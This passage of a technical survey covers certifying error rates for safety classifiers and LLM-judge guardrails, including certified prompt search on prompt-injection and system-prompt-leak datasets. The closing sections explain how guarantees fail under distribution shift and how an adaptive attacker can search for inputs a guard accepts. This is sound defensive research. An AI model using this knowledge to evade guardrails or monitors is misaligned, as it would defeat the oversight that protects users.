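The rank rule works because a stricter offset can't raise the joint rate or the miss rate. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for this property by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The user writes down a finite list of candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its error rate exceeds the target. The procedure certifies the setting if the p-value is small enough to reject that hypothesis.

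For yes-or-no errors, the p-value is the binomial tail B(k; n, α), where k is the number of errors on n examples. Comparing it with δ/m is the same as comparing a corrected Clopper–Pearson limit with α. Learn-then-Test fixes each candidate's offset in advance and counts the unsafe examples it accepts, whereas the earlier rule from Carlevaro and colleagues fixes that count in advance and uses the data to find the matching offset. A candidate can also combine several settings, such as a classifier, an offset and a rule for abstaining.

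The guarantee covers every certified setting at once, so the user may again choose among them with the same data. Dividing δ by m is one way to get this guarantee. Another is fixed-sequence testing, in which the user orders the candidates beforehand, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ however many candidates there are.

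For the joint rate, the natural order is from the strictest offset to the laxest. The team continues to laxer offsets as long as the classifier accepts at most four unsafe examples. On a fine enough grid, it stops next to the fifth boundary offset, where the binomial rule also places the offset. Comparing many offsets of one classifier therefore doesn't force a stricter choice when the error rate never falls as the offset loosens.

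### Bounding the unsafe share

The unsafe share is the proportion of accepted inputs that are unsafe. It does not necessarily fall as the offset rises, so controlling it requires the more general method. We write u for its target.

1. Before looking at the calibration set, list m candidates, each consisting of a classifier and an offset.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration inputs, a, and the unsafe ones among them, k.
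3. Certify the candidate if B(k; a, u) ≤ δ/m.
4. Deploy any certified candidate. If there are none, reject every input.

The test is valid for every possible number of accepted inputs, a, even though a varies from sample to sample. This is because, for an offset fixed in advance, each accepted input is unsafe with a probability equal to the true unsafe share, independently of the others.

Suppose the team wants an unsafe share of at most 2% with 95% confidence. It lists five offsets for one classifier, so it tests each one at the 1% level. The unsafe counts below follow from the sorted list of boundary offsets, and the acceptance counts are made up for illustration.

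| Offset ρ | Accepted a | Unsafe k | Share in the sample | B(k; a, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 151 | 1 | 0.66% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 322 | 2 | 0.62% | 4.4% |
| 1.0 | 563 | 3 | 0.53% | 0.38% |
| 0.8 | 654 | 4 | 0.61% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 767 | 7 | 0.91% | 1.4% |

The procedure certifies the offsets 1.0 and 0.8, and the team would choose 0.8 because it accepts more inputs. The two strictest offsets fail for lack of evidence. At a level of 1%, certifying a target of 2% requires at least 228 accepted inputs even if none is unsafe, and the offset of 2.0 accepts only 151.

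Fixed-sequence testing could do better here, depending on the order. Starting at 2.0 would certify nothing. If the team had decided beforehand to test 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.5, all three would have passed at the 5% level, and the team could have used 0.5. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded the sparse end of the list, where the classifier accepted fewer than 25 calibration images.

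In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated 200 calibration inputs at base rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. They chose the loosest threshold that met a 5% target for the unsafe share in the sample, with no margin. The unsafe share on 5,000 test inputs then exceeded 5% in 49–73% of trials. It never exceeded the target when they used Clopper–Pearson limits corrected for all 200 thresholds, but this rule certified almost nothing at 5%. When the base rate and target were both 10%, the corrected rule accepted 55% of inputs on average and Hoeffding's inequality accepted none, although accepting every input would already have met the target.

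*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced an early form of this method, called selection with guaranteed risk, for networks that may decline to answer. It limits the error rate among answered inputs. The algorithm sorts n calibration inputs by the network's confidence and runs a binary search for the most permissive threshold whose Clopper–Pearson limit meets the target. It divides δ by the number of search steps, ⌈log₂ n⌉, which is 13 for 5,000 inputs.

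This correction looks too small because the proof sketch treats the threshold at each step as fixed, while the search picks it after seeing the errors at earlier steps. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached (nearly 5,000) would remove the doubt.

The paper's numbers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, also don't support its stated confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv report an error limit of 0.99% with 99.9% confidence while the network answers 78% of inputs. Their percentages correspond to 31 errors among 3,911 answered images. From these counts, the 99.9% limit is about 1.3% for a single fixed threshold and 1.5% after division by 13. If the true error rate were 1%, a result this good would occur about 11% of the time, not 0.1%. The threshold may well be fine, since the network's error rate on separate test images was 0.92%.

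### Classifiers that answer only "block" or "allow"

Some classifiers have no usable score, so there is no offset to adjust. A common example is a general-purpose language model that screens messages for another AI system. The developer gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that describe what counts as an attack and limit its reply to one word, "block" or "allow". With many commercial models, the developer can't see the probabilities behind that word.

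The developer can still change the system prompt. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, treat each possible prompt as a separate classifier. They look for a prompt that allows as many harmless messages as possible and whose miss rate, here the share of attacks allowed through, is certified to be below α. Learn-then-Test works for this, unlike the rank rule, because it doesn't need the prompts to have a natural order from lax to strict. They note that an earlier method, Prompt Risk Control, already used Learn-then-Test to choose from a fixed set of prompts.

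Their simpler procedure, certified prompt search (CPS), has three stages:

1. An automatic prompt optimizer writes 20 prompts, each from a different random sample of the training data.
2. The model judges a separate certification set with each prompt. CPS keeps the prompts whose Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate, at level δ/20, is at most α.
3. Of these, CPS chooses the prompt that allows the most harmless certification messages.

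Jawad and colleagues set δ to 10% and split it evenly across 20 prompts, so each prompt has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrongly certified. This is a strict requirement when there are few attacks to test on. One of their data sets has 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt can miss only 5 of them (3.4%) and still be certified to have a miss rate of at most 10%. It could miss 9 if it were the only candidate. If none of the 20 prompts qualifies, CPS returns no prompt.

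### Searching with feedback from the holdout set

Prompts written in response to an empty result depend on the certification set, so no fixed value of m covers them if they are tested on that same set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger of reusing a holdout set. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They selected attributes whose correlation with the label agreed between a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A classifier built from 500 such attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set.

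Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If the training and holdout estimates roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst receives the holdout estimate with random noise added, and the algorithm gives only a limited number of such answers. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) turns the idea into a method called Guess and Check, which gives a confidence interval with each answer. In the paper's experiments, once the data set had about 2,000 examples, Guess and Check answered more questions than using fresh data for each one.

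Jawad and colleagues build their second procedure, CRISP, on Guess and Check. In each round, a language model rewrites up to two prompts. It makes an already certified prompt more permissive, using harmless training messages that the prompt wrongly blocked, and makes an uncertified one stricter, using attacks that it missed. Each new prompt goes through the following check:

1. Compute a Clopper–Pearson limit on its miss rate from the training attacks. If the limit is above α, turn the prompt down without consulting the certification set.
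2. Otherwise, compute the limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is the higher of the two, report the training limit.
3. If not, report a rounded estimate from the certification set plus a margin, and count the check as failed. Failed checks make later checks stricter.

The proof works because the reports are coarse. Given the training data and the rewriting model's random choices, each possible sequence of reports determines the next prompt, so one could in principle write out the whole tree of prompts before opening the certification set. Jawad and colleagues give each branch a share of δ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that the guarantee fails on any branch is then at most δ.

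The shares shrink quickly. With δ = 10%, the failure chance is 3.7% for the first check, 0.41% for the third and 0.037% for the tenth, even if none has failed. CRISP therefore tests more strictly than CPS from the third check onwards. CRISP's advantage comes from writing prompts that are easier to certify.

### What the certified prompts achieved

The experiments covered four data sets. BIPIA contains documents, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, and Deepset contains users' direct attempts to do the same. The other two test whether the judge detects when an assistant's reply reveals its confidential system prompt (SPL) or private personal information (SID). The next table gives results for BIPIA and Deepset on held-out test data. Each entry shows the percentage of attacks missed, then the percentage of harmless messages allowed. A dash means that no prompt qualified.

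| Judge and target α | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6 / 84 | 2 / 58 | – | 2 / 83 |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12 / 86 | 11 / 86 | 5 / 97 | 13 / 95 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25 / 88 | 20 / 86 | 16 / 96 | 11 / 96 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | – | 1 / 78 | – | 4 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | – | 14 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 5 / 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17 / 86 | 18 / 89 | 15 / 100 | 9 / 100 |

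Every certified prompt met its target. CPS found no prompt in four of the twelve cases, while CRISP found one in all twelve. In the other eight, neither method was consistently better. At the 10% target on BIPIA, the CPS prompt for GPT-4o mini allowed 84% of harmless messages, compared with 58% for the CRISP prompt.

On the other two data sets, the judge was GPT-5.4 mini and the target was 30%. For leaked system prompts, CPS missed 21% of violations and allowed 78% of harmless replies, while CRISP missed 8% and allowed 60%. For private information, CPS missed 15% and allowed 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and allowed 96%.

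Ordinary prompt optimizers, which maximize average accuracy, sometimes did about as well. On BIPIA with GPT-4o mini, ProTeGi missed 19% of attacks and allowed 80% of harmless documents. GEPA missed 33% of attacks and MIPROv2 missed 37%. A developer using these optimizers cannot control the miss rate.

A single test set can't show how often the guarantee holds, so Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA. At a target of 20%, it found a certified prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 prompts had a test miss rate of 20% or less. Their average miss rate was 9%, so the certificates were quite conservative. At a target of 30%, all 50 runs succeeded, and the average miss rate was 15%.

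Most of the improvement came early in the search. In one run on BIPIA with a 20% target, the starting prompt failed certification. The first rewrite passed but allowed only 50% of harmless test documents. That share rose to 83% after ten rounds and was still 83% after thirty more.

The paper also proves that the chosen prompt is nearly as permissive as the best certified one, but this guarantee is loose. For CRISP, with the 897 harmless certification documents in BIPIA and another 10% chance of failure, it only ensures that the gap is at most 12 percentage points. The proof requires that the search not use those harmless documents before the final choice, so CRISP uses training data to decide which prompts to rewrite.

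## Conditions for the guarantee and what happens when they fail

The proof of the binomial rule uses probability in only one step. Let q be the value that a fraction ε of future inputs exceeds. Each calibration value must reach q with probability at least ε, independently of the others. This requirement fails if the classifier was trained on the calibration examples, if the examples are near-copies of one another, or if they come from a different population than future inputs. The labels must also be correct and the rule must reject ties, so that the event in the bound is the acceptance of an unsafe input.

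### Examples the classifier has not seen

Training usually lowers an unsafe example's boundary offset, so a training example reaches q less often than a fresh one would, and the calibrated offset is too lax. Suppose 50 of the team's 100 unsafe examples were also in the training set, and their boundary offsets are all too low to be among the five largest. The fifth value on the list is then the fifth-largest of only 50 fresh ones. For a 10% target miss rate, this raises the chance of failure from 2.4% to B(4; 50, 0.1), or 43%.

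A leak of this kind is hard to notice because it only makes the classifier look good. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect on CodeT5+, a language model for program code, which was used to detect vulnerable code in three data sets. The researchers added between 20% and 100% of the test set to the training data, and the F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, rose almost linearly with the leaked share. So even a small overlap inflates the score, without a sudden jump that would reveal the leak.

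A team can search for overlap by comparing each test example with the most similar training example. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains guards to check the individual steps of an AI agent, does this using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training instruction. That makes near-copies unlikely, although a loose paraphrase could still score below 0.90.

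This audit requires access to the training data, which developers of large language models rarely publish. A team building on one of these models can instead calibrate on examples collected after the model's training ended. Public benchmarks are a poor choice because the model may have trained on them. Using the calibration set to choose among several classifiers is a less serious violation, and the union bound already accounts for it.

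### Independent draws

Near-duplicates make the calibration set larger but add almost no information. Suppose the team's 100 unsafe examples come from 20 braking scenarios, each simulated five times with tiny changes. The five largest boundary offsets then probably all belong to one scenario, so the fifth-largest is roughly the largest of 20 independent values. The chance of missing a 10% target is then 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With ten scenarios simulated ten times each, it is 35%.

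*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) analyses clustered scores in general. In the extreme case, b clusters of m near-identical scores behave like b independent draws rather than b × m. A 10% target at 95% confidence needs at least 29 independent draws, so 20 scenarios are too few in this case, however many times the team simulates each one.

Duplication on this scale occurs in widely used safety data. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests for testing language models, were near-identical to others in the set at a similarity of 0.95. A threshold calibrated on AdvBench as if all its requests were independent would have a much higher chance of failure than its formula gives.

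The first fix is to treat each scenario as one unit. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, does this when it splits its data. It groups questions that share a core idea into families and puts each family entirely in either the development set or the test set (18 and 42 families per subject area). This keeps near-copies of a question from appearing in both sets. It doesn't make the examples within a set independent, so a team that calibrates on them still has to count families rather than examples.

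If the families are independent, drawing one example at random from each gives independent draws, but the result depends on which examples are drawn. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) repeats the draw many times and averages the resulting p-values. An average of valid p-values is not always valid, but twice the average is, so the guaranteed error limit doubles from α to 2α. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses all the repeated measurements and keeps the limit at α, but this limit holds only on average over calibration draws.

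These methods also change the population that the guarantee covers. If the calibration set contains one frame from each of 50 videos, the guarantee applies to a random frame from a new video, and a ten-second video counts as much as an hour-long one.

### Correct labels

The proof gives every input labelled safe the lowest possible value, so if an unsafe input is mislabelled safe, its true boundary offset is missing from the sorted list. Suppose five of the 900 inputs the experts labelled safe are actually unsafe, and all five have boundary offsets above 0.7. At the team's offset of 0.7, the classifier accepts nine unsafe examples instead of four, and 0.7 is the tenth-largest true boundary offset. A rule that uses the tenth-largest value breaks the 1% joint target in 46% of calibration draws.

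Let η be the share of unsafe inputs that experts label safe. How much these errors weaken the guarantee depends on which inputs the experts mislabel. The table shows the limits that still hold when η = 5%, the base rate is 10%, and the original targets are 1% for the joint rate and 10% for the miss rate.

| Overlooked inputs | Joint rate at most | Miss rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection of unsafe inputs | ε ÷ (1 − η) = 1.05% | α = 10% |
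| All among those the classifier accepts | ε + η × base rate = 1.5% | (1 − η)α + η = 14.5% |

Random labeling mistakes do little harm. The miss-rate bound still holds because the remaining unsafe examples are a smaller but still random sample of unsafe inputs. Mistakes on inputs that also fool the classifier (the second row) are more worrying, and I think they are closer to what happens in practice. For example, a radiologist and a classifier can both miss pneumonia when its signs on an X-ray are very faint.

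The opposite mistake, labelling safe inputs unsafe, makes the classifier too strict. Yao, Rava and colleagues demonstrate this in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), using the same two Gaussian distributions as before, centred at 0 for unsafe inputs and 2 for safe ones. 15% of the examples labelled unsafe are really safe. These mislabelled examples have most of the highest scores, so a 5% target raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.52. The true miss rate is then only 0.6%, but the classifier accepts 30% of safe inputs instead of 64%.

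Their corrected algorithm lowers the threshold again, using an expert's estimate of how many labels are wrong. This estimate must be deliberately low. In their simulations, even an estimate that was right on average failed to control the miss rate with the stated confidence, because it sometimes corrected too much. The method also assumes wrong labels occur at random within each class, so it gives no protection when experts overlook the unsafe inputs that look safe.

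A second expert can check for overlooked unsafe inputs by re-examining a random sample of those that the first experts labelled safe and the classifier accepts. This takes a lot of work, because even if none of 300 sampled inputs turns out to be unsafe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of overlooked cases among all such inputs is still 1%, as large as the joint target.

### Ties and saturated scores

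The lemma limits the probability that a new value lies strictly above the r-th largest, so the classifier must reject an input whose boundary offset equals ρ. The acceptance rule f(x, ρ) < 0 does this, although one line in the proof by Carlevaro and colleagues has ≥ where the argument needs >. If the classifier accepted ties, it would mark every unsafe input with a boundary offset of exactly ρ as safe, and the bound doesn't cover those errors. The limit on false alarms in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) similarly allows tied scores because the detector raises an alarm only when the score is strictly above the threshold.

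Rejecting ties keeps the guarantee valid, but it can make the classifier useless if many scores are tied. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before judging whether a chatbot request or reply is harmful. Its score is the probability it assigns to its final verdict, and 99.8% of these scores were at zero or one because the reasoning has usually already determined the verdict.

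Calibration can then do hardly anything except keep the guard's own verdicts or make it reject everything. Suppose we calibrated such a guard on 100 unsafe examples with r = 5. If it gave five or more of them a harm score of zero, it would reject every input, like the neural network with rounded scores. If it gave four or fewer a score of zero, the fifth-lowest harm score would normally be one, and the guard would accept every input that scored below that.

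Na instead limited false alarms and found that when the guard could flag at most 1% of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A smaller guard that scores content directly, without written reasoning, had much smoother scores. Its stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average.

Jawad and colleagues note that deployed guards often return only a yes-or-no flag or a coarse severity level instead of a score. The language-model scores in the email trial in the next section are coarse too. If the underlying numbers are available, ranking inputs by the output before the sigmoid can break some of the ties. Otherwise, the team can order tied inputs by giving each one an independent random number. The guarantee then holds without the classifier having to reject the whole tied group, but two identical inputs may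 get different answers.

### A calibration set that matches deployment

The population of future inputs determines q, so calibration values must reach q as often as future values do. This step doesn't use the training data, so a team can train on simulations and calibrate on real cases. If it trained on real cases and calibrated on simulations, the guarantee would hold only for simulations.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests guardrails that compare texts to detect problems in AI agents, shows how badly a threshold can transfer to new inputs. The threshold raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On another 192 replies per model, with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 36% for the other. If the first 192 replies had been independent draws from the same population, the 95% upper limit on the alert rate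 would have been 1.6%, so chance in the calibration draw can't explain the increase. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The error can also go the other way. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold that 10% of ordinary text from the Pile, a large text collection, should exceed. Held-out text from the Pile exceeded it at that rate, but the rate was 3.8% for answers full of numbers and 12.7% for instructions from a chat data set.

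### When only the base rate changes

Unsafe inputs may become more common in the population, or the unsafe inputs themselves may change. These two changes affect the bounds differently.

If only the base rate changes, the miss-rate bound still holds, but the joint rate rises and falls in proportion to the base rate and can exceed its bound when the base rate increases. Jawad and colleagues bound a miss rate, so they assume only that attacks and harmless messages are each a random sample of their own class, whatever the proportion of the two classes.

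A team that needs a joint bound but expects the base rate to change can get one by bounding the miss rate. The target miss rate is the joint target divided by the highest plausible base rate. With ε = 1% and a base rate of at most 20%, that is 1% / 20% = 5%. For 100 unsafe examples, this gives r = 2, and the offset rises from 0.7 to 1.6.

Unlabelled inputs can reveal the new base rate. Suppose that at the offset of 0.7 the classifier rejects 96% of unsafe calibration inputs and 20% of safe ones, which makes 27.6% of all inputs. If it later rejects 35%, and only the base rate π has changed, then

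0.96π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.35

which gives π ≈ 20%. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) develops calibration for this situation, using labelled examples from the old population and unlabelled ones from the new. It keeps a failure chance δ, so the method has to allow for error in the estimated class shares. But if the unsafe inputs themselves have also changed, the 96% no longer applies and the estimate of π can be badly wrong.

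### How the ideal offset follows the base rate

If the base rate changes, we must recalibrate to keep the guarantee on the joint rate. In 2025, Carlevaro and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which requires each accepted input to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Under that standard, we can calculate the new offset directly. We can derive the formula from the first section in three steps.

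1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is safe are its density among safe inputs divided by its density among unsafe inputs, times (1 − π) ÷ π.
2. The point x belongs to the safe region when these odds are at least (1 − ε) ÷ ε.
3. Let f(x) be the logarithm of the density among unsafe inputs divided by the density among safe ones. Taking logarithms turns the condition into f(x) + ρ ≤ 0, with

ρ = ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε) − ln((1 − π) ÷ π)

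The paper's formula gives a radius that increases as the region grows, so its sign is the opposite of the one here. One intermediate line of the proof has a sign error, but the final result is correct.

Only the second term contains the base rate. When π changes to π′, the ideal offset therefore moves by the change in log-odds,

ln(π′ ÷ (1 − π′)) − ln(π ÷ (1 − π))

whatever the value of ε. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. An engineer with an accurate logistic regression can make this correction without new labels, as long as safe and unsafe inputs each keep their own distribution.

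The derivation works for any two densities, although Carlevaro and colleagues state it for exponential families. That assumption gives the region a simple shape. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, for example, the boundary is a plane, and changing the base rate shifts the plane without tilting it.

When the densities are unknown, an ordinary support vector machine may learn a different boundary shape from data with 5% safe inputs than from data with 95%. The paper's Multi Cost SVM reduces this dependence on the class proportions by training several machines at once. Each machine weighs the two kinds of error differently and has its own offset, but all of them share one set of feature weights. In a test on Gaussian data, the shared weights changed little once the method used about ten machines. Even with this method, the formula for ρ depends on how well f approximates the true log-ratio.

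### When the unsafe inputs change

If the unsafe inputs themselves change, both bounds can fail. For example, the classifier may rate a new kind of collision or a new strain of pneumonia as safer than the old kinds. The calibration set gives no guarantee about the changed inputs unless the change is limited in some way, but a simple limit is enough to derive a simple bound.

Let P be the distribution of unsafe inputs in calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. Suppose that no group of unsafe inputs is more than Λ (lambda) times as likely under Q as under P. The miss rate in deployment is then at most Λα, with the original confidence 1 − δ:

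1. After calibration, let A be the set of inputs that the classifier accepts.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration guarantee gives P(A) ≤ α.
3. The limit on the change holds for every set of inputs, including A, so Q(A) ≤ Λ · P(A) ≤ Λα.

The same argument bounds the joint rate by Λε if Λ is computed from each unsafe group's share of all inputs. Λ then also accounts for changes in the base rate.

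To keep the miss rate below 10% when Λ = 2, the team calibrates for 5%, which again gives r = 2 and an offset of 1.6. With 100 unsafe examples and 95% confidence, the lowest miss rate the team can calibrate for is just under 3%, so it can allow for Λ up to about 3.4.

A value for Λ is hard to justify. If deployment contains a kind of unsafe input that never occurs in the calibration population, Λ is infinite. The team can then assume an upper limit on the share of such inputs instead. If 5% of unsafe inputs are of a new kind and the rest are distributed as in the calibration population, the miss rate is at most 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, even if the classifier marks all the new ones safe.

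The team can compare recent decision values with those from calibration to detect a change without labels, but this comparison can't show whether inputs with familiar values have become more often unsafe. The team needs experts to check that by labeling a fresh random sample, including some of the inputs that the classifier marks safe.

### Weighting the calibration examples

When the team knows how the population has changed, it can weight its calibration examples to get a tighter bound than the worst case. Suppose 80 of its unsafe examples come from dry roads and 20 from icy ones, but in winter half of all unsafe manoeuvres happen on ice. The team weights each example by its road type's share of unsafe manoeuvres in winter, divided by that type's share of the unsafe calibration examples. Each icy example gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and each dry one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Without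 weights, Λ would be 2.5 and the 10% bound would become 25%.

Weighted conformal prediction replaces the count of examples with a sum of weights. The classifier accepts a new input if

(W + w) ÷ (total weight + w) ≤ α

where w is the weight of the new input and W is the combined weight of the unsafe examples whose boundary offsets are at least as large. If all weights are 1, this is the average rule r = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Here the total weight is 100. With α = 10%, the classifier accepts an icy input if the examples that look at least as safe weigh no more than 7.75 together, which allows three icy examples or twelve dry ones.

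Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. Its effective size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 64 examples instead of 100.

Like the average rule, this method has no separate failure chance δ. The team can restore one by keeping all 20 icy examples and keeping each dry one with probability 0.625 ÷ 2.5, or one quarter. The roughly 40 examples that remain are a random sample from winter conditions, so the binomial rule applies. With exactly 40 examples, the rule allows only r = 1 for a 10% target. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) covers the general case with a failure chance δ. Covariate shift means the mix of inputs changes, but the probability that a given input is unsafe stays the same.

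The guarantee depends on correct weights. For roads, the team needs to know the share of icy cases, and the unsafe manoeuvres on ice must resemble those in the calibration set. For images or text, it would have to estimate how much more common each input has become, and errors in that estimate carry over to the bound. Another version, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to Barber and others (2023), uses weighted quantiles and doesn't require knowing exactly how the distribution has changed. Its guarantee weakens as the difference between the calibration and deployment distributions grows.

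### Recalibrating after deployment

The most direct response to change is to draw a new calibration set at regular intervals, but each new set has its own chance of failure. If the team recalibrates every month with δ = 5%, the chance of at least one bad month in a year can be as high as 60%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team divides δ by 12. For 100 unsafe examples and a 10% target miss rate, r then falls from 5 to 3, and ρ would rise from 0.7 to 1.3 with the boundary offsets in the running example. The population also has to stay stable between sampling and the next recalibration.

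Online recalibration adjusts the offset after every unsafe input instead. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès brought this kind of correction to conformal prediction in 2021. In its simplest form, with a step size s, the rule is

new ρ = ρ + s(e − α)

where e is 1 if the classifier accepted the unsafe input and 0 if it rejected it. An acceptance makes the classifier noticeably stricter, while each rejection makes it slightly laxer.

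Adding up the steps over T unsafe inputs shows that the share accepted is exactly

α + (final ρ − initial ρ) ÷ (sT)

If a neural network's boundary offsets lie between −½ and ½, ρ never exceeds ½ + s, because it increases only after an acceptance and no input is accepted once ρ reaches ½. With s = 0.05 and a starting offset of 0, the share of unsafe inputs accepted is at most α + 11 ÷ T, so after 1,000 unsafe inputs it exceeds the target α by at most 1.1 percentage points. This bound holds for any distribution of inputs, even if they aren't independent.

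The result limits only the long-run share of unsafe inputs that are accepted. With a 10% target, the network in this example could start from an offset of 0, accept 12 unsafe inputs in a row after a sudden change, and still meet the target by accepting a smaller share later. The rule also requires identifying every unsafe input, including those the classifier rejected. This is usually possible in a clinic that sends rejected patients for further tests, but when a car brakes because its classifier predicts a collision, there is no way to find out whether one would have happened.

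### Inputs that an attacker can alter slightly

An attacker chooses inputs after the team has fixed the offset, so these inputs are not random draws from any population. The guarantee can still hold if the attacker only modifies an ordinary input within known limits. The usual model of these limits is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of the original. For images, the changes may be too small for a person to see. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that such changes can drastically reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction.

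Adversarially robust conformal prediction calibrates on the worst case. For each unsafe calibration example, we replace the boundary offset with the largest one that any input in the ball around it can have. We then take the r-th largest of these worst-case values as ρ. The values are still independent draws from one population, so the lemma applies to them. If a new unsafe input has a worst-case value of at most ρ, the classifier rejects it however the attacker alters it within the ball. Only the unaltered input has to come from the calibration population.

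Finding the true worst case for a neural network is usually too hard, and a search over many perturbations may miss it. The methods therefore calculate an upper bound on the worst case. If no allowed change can raise a boundary offset by more than M, the team can calibrate as usual and add M to the result. With M = 0.3, its offset goes from 0.7 to 1.0.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies this version with a failure chance δ to controllers. The controller itself is the "attacker" there, because changing its policy changes the situations it encounters. The paper accounts for sampling error with the same margin as Vovk's simpler condition, so the binomial tail would again be tighter.

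Most of the research has aimed to find smaller values of M. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues introduced the robust method in 2022 with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input so that the average score changes slowly as the input changes. Yan and colleagues (2024) then made the resulting label sets much smaller. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how much a small change in the input can change the output, and M follows from that limit.

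Smoothing works with any network. If an event has probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance d can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d ÷ σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.14, a probability of 2.7% can rise to at most 5%. Calibrating on noisy inputs for a 2.7% error rate therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 5% when an attacker can move each input by up to 0.14.

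The original methods ran the network on many noisy copies of each input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduced this to one copy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) extends the idea to robustness certificates, which confirm that no change within the ball can alter a classifier's prediction. It replaces the certificate computed for each input with a calibrated test that needs far less computation. On ImageNet, with the σ and distance above, the full method certified 70% of images using 1,950 runs of the network per image, while the test certified 56% using one. The test guarantees that, on average over calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs pass it even though an attacker has changed their prediction. Unsafe inputs that the classifier would have accepted without any attack don't count towards this 5%.

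Another way to limit M is to compute the score only from features the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach for network traffic. If the score ignores every feature the attacker controls, M is zero and the protection is exact, but the detector may lose useful information.

Language is harder to handle because, as Kezins and colleagues point out, there is still no practical definition of a ball that contains the texts with roughly the same meaning. Zargarbashi and colleagues can handle balls made by inserting or deleting a few words, but a complete rewrite may keep a request's meaning and still lie far outside such a ball.

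### An attacker who can search freely

No calibration set covers an attacker who can submit any input. At a miss rate of 1%, the classifier accepts one in a hundred unsafe inputs from the calibration population. An attacker can search for these inputs and reuse one repeatedly, whereas an ordinary user encounters them only by chance. The attacker's distribution Q in the earlier bound then puts all its weight on accepted inputs, so Λ is at least 1 ÷ α and the bound Λα is at least 100%.

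Adding known attacks to the calibration set gives a bound only for future attacks drawn from the same collection, and an attacker can choose others. Kezins and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. Even if every attack the testers try fails, a different attack could still succeed.

They drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. In all three guard classifiers, every box arrangement they tried contained points that scored below the threshold and so would be marked safe, even with the pessimistic threshold that had caught all 100 harmful evaluation texts. This rules out a proof of safety over these boxes. It doesn't demonstrate a successful attack, because the calculation doesn't produce a text for any of these points, and some may not correspond to a real text.

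With a stricter offset, an attacker needs more attempts to find an unsafe input that the classifier marks safe, but can still find one. At a 1% miss rate, someone who submits 300 random unsafe inputs has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting that person to ten attempts reduces the chance to about 10%, while cutting the miss rate tenfold and still allowing 300 attempts reduces it only to about 26%. A skilled attacker will do better than random, and the team can't estimate how much better from the calibration data.

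## Testing the calibrated classifier and what published trials found

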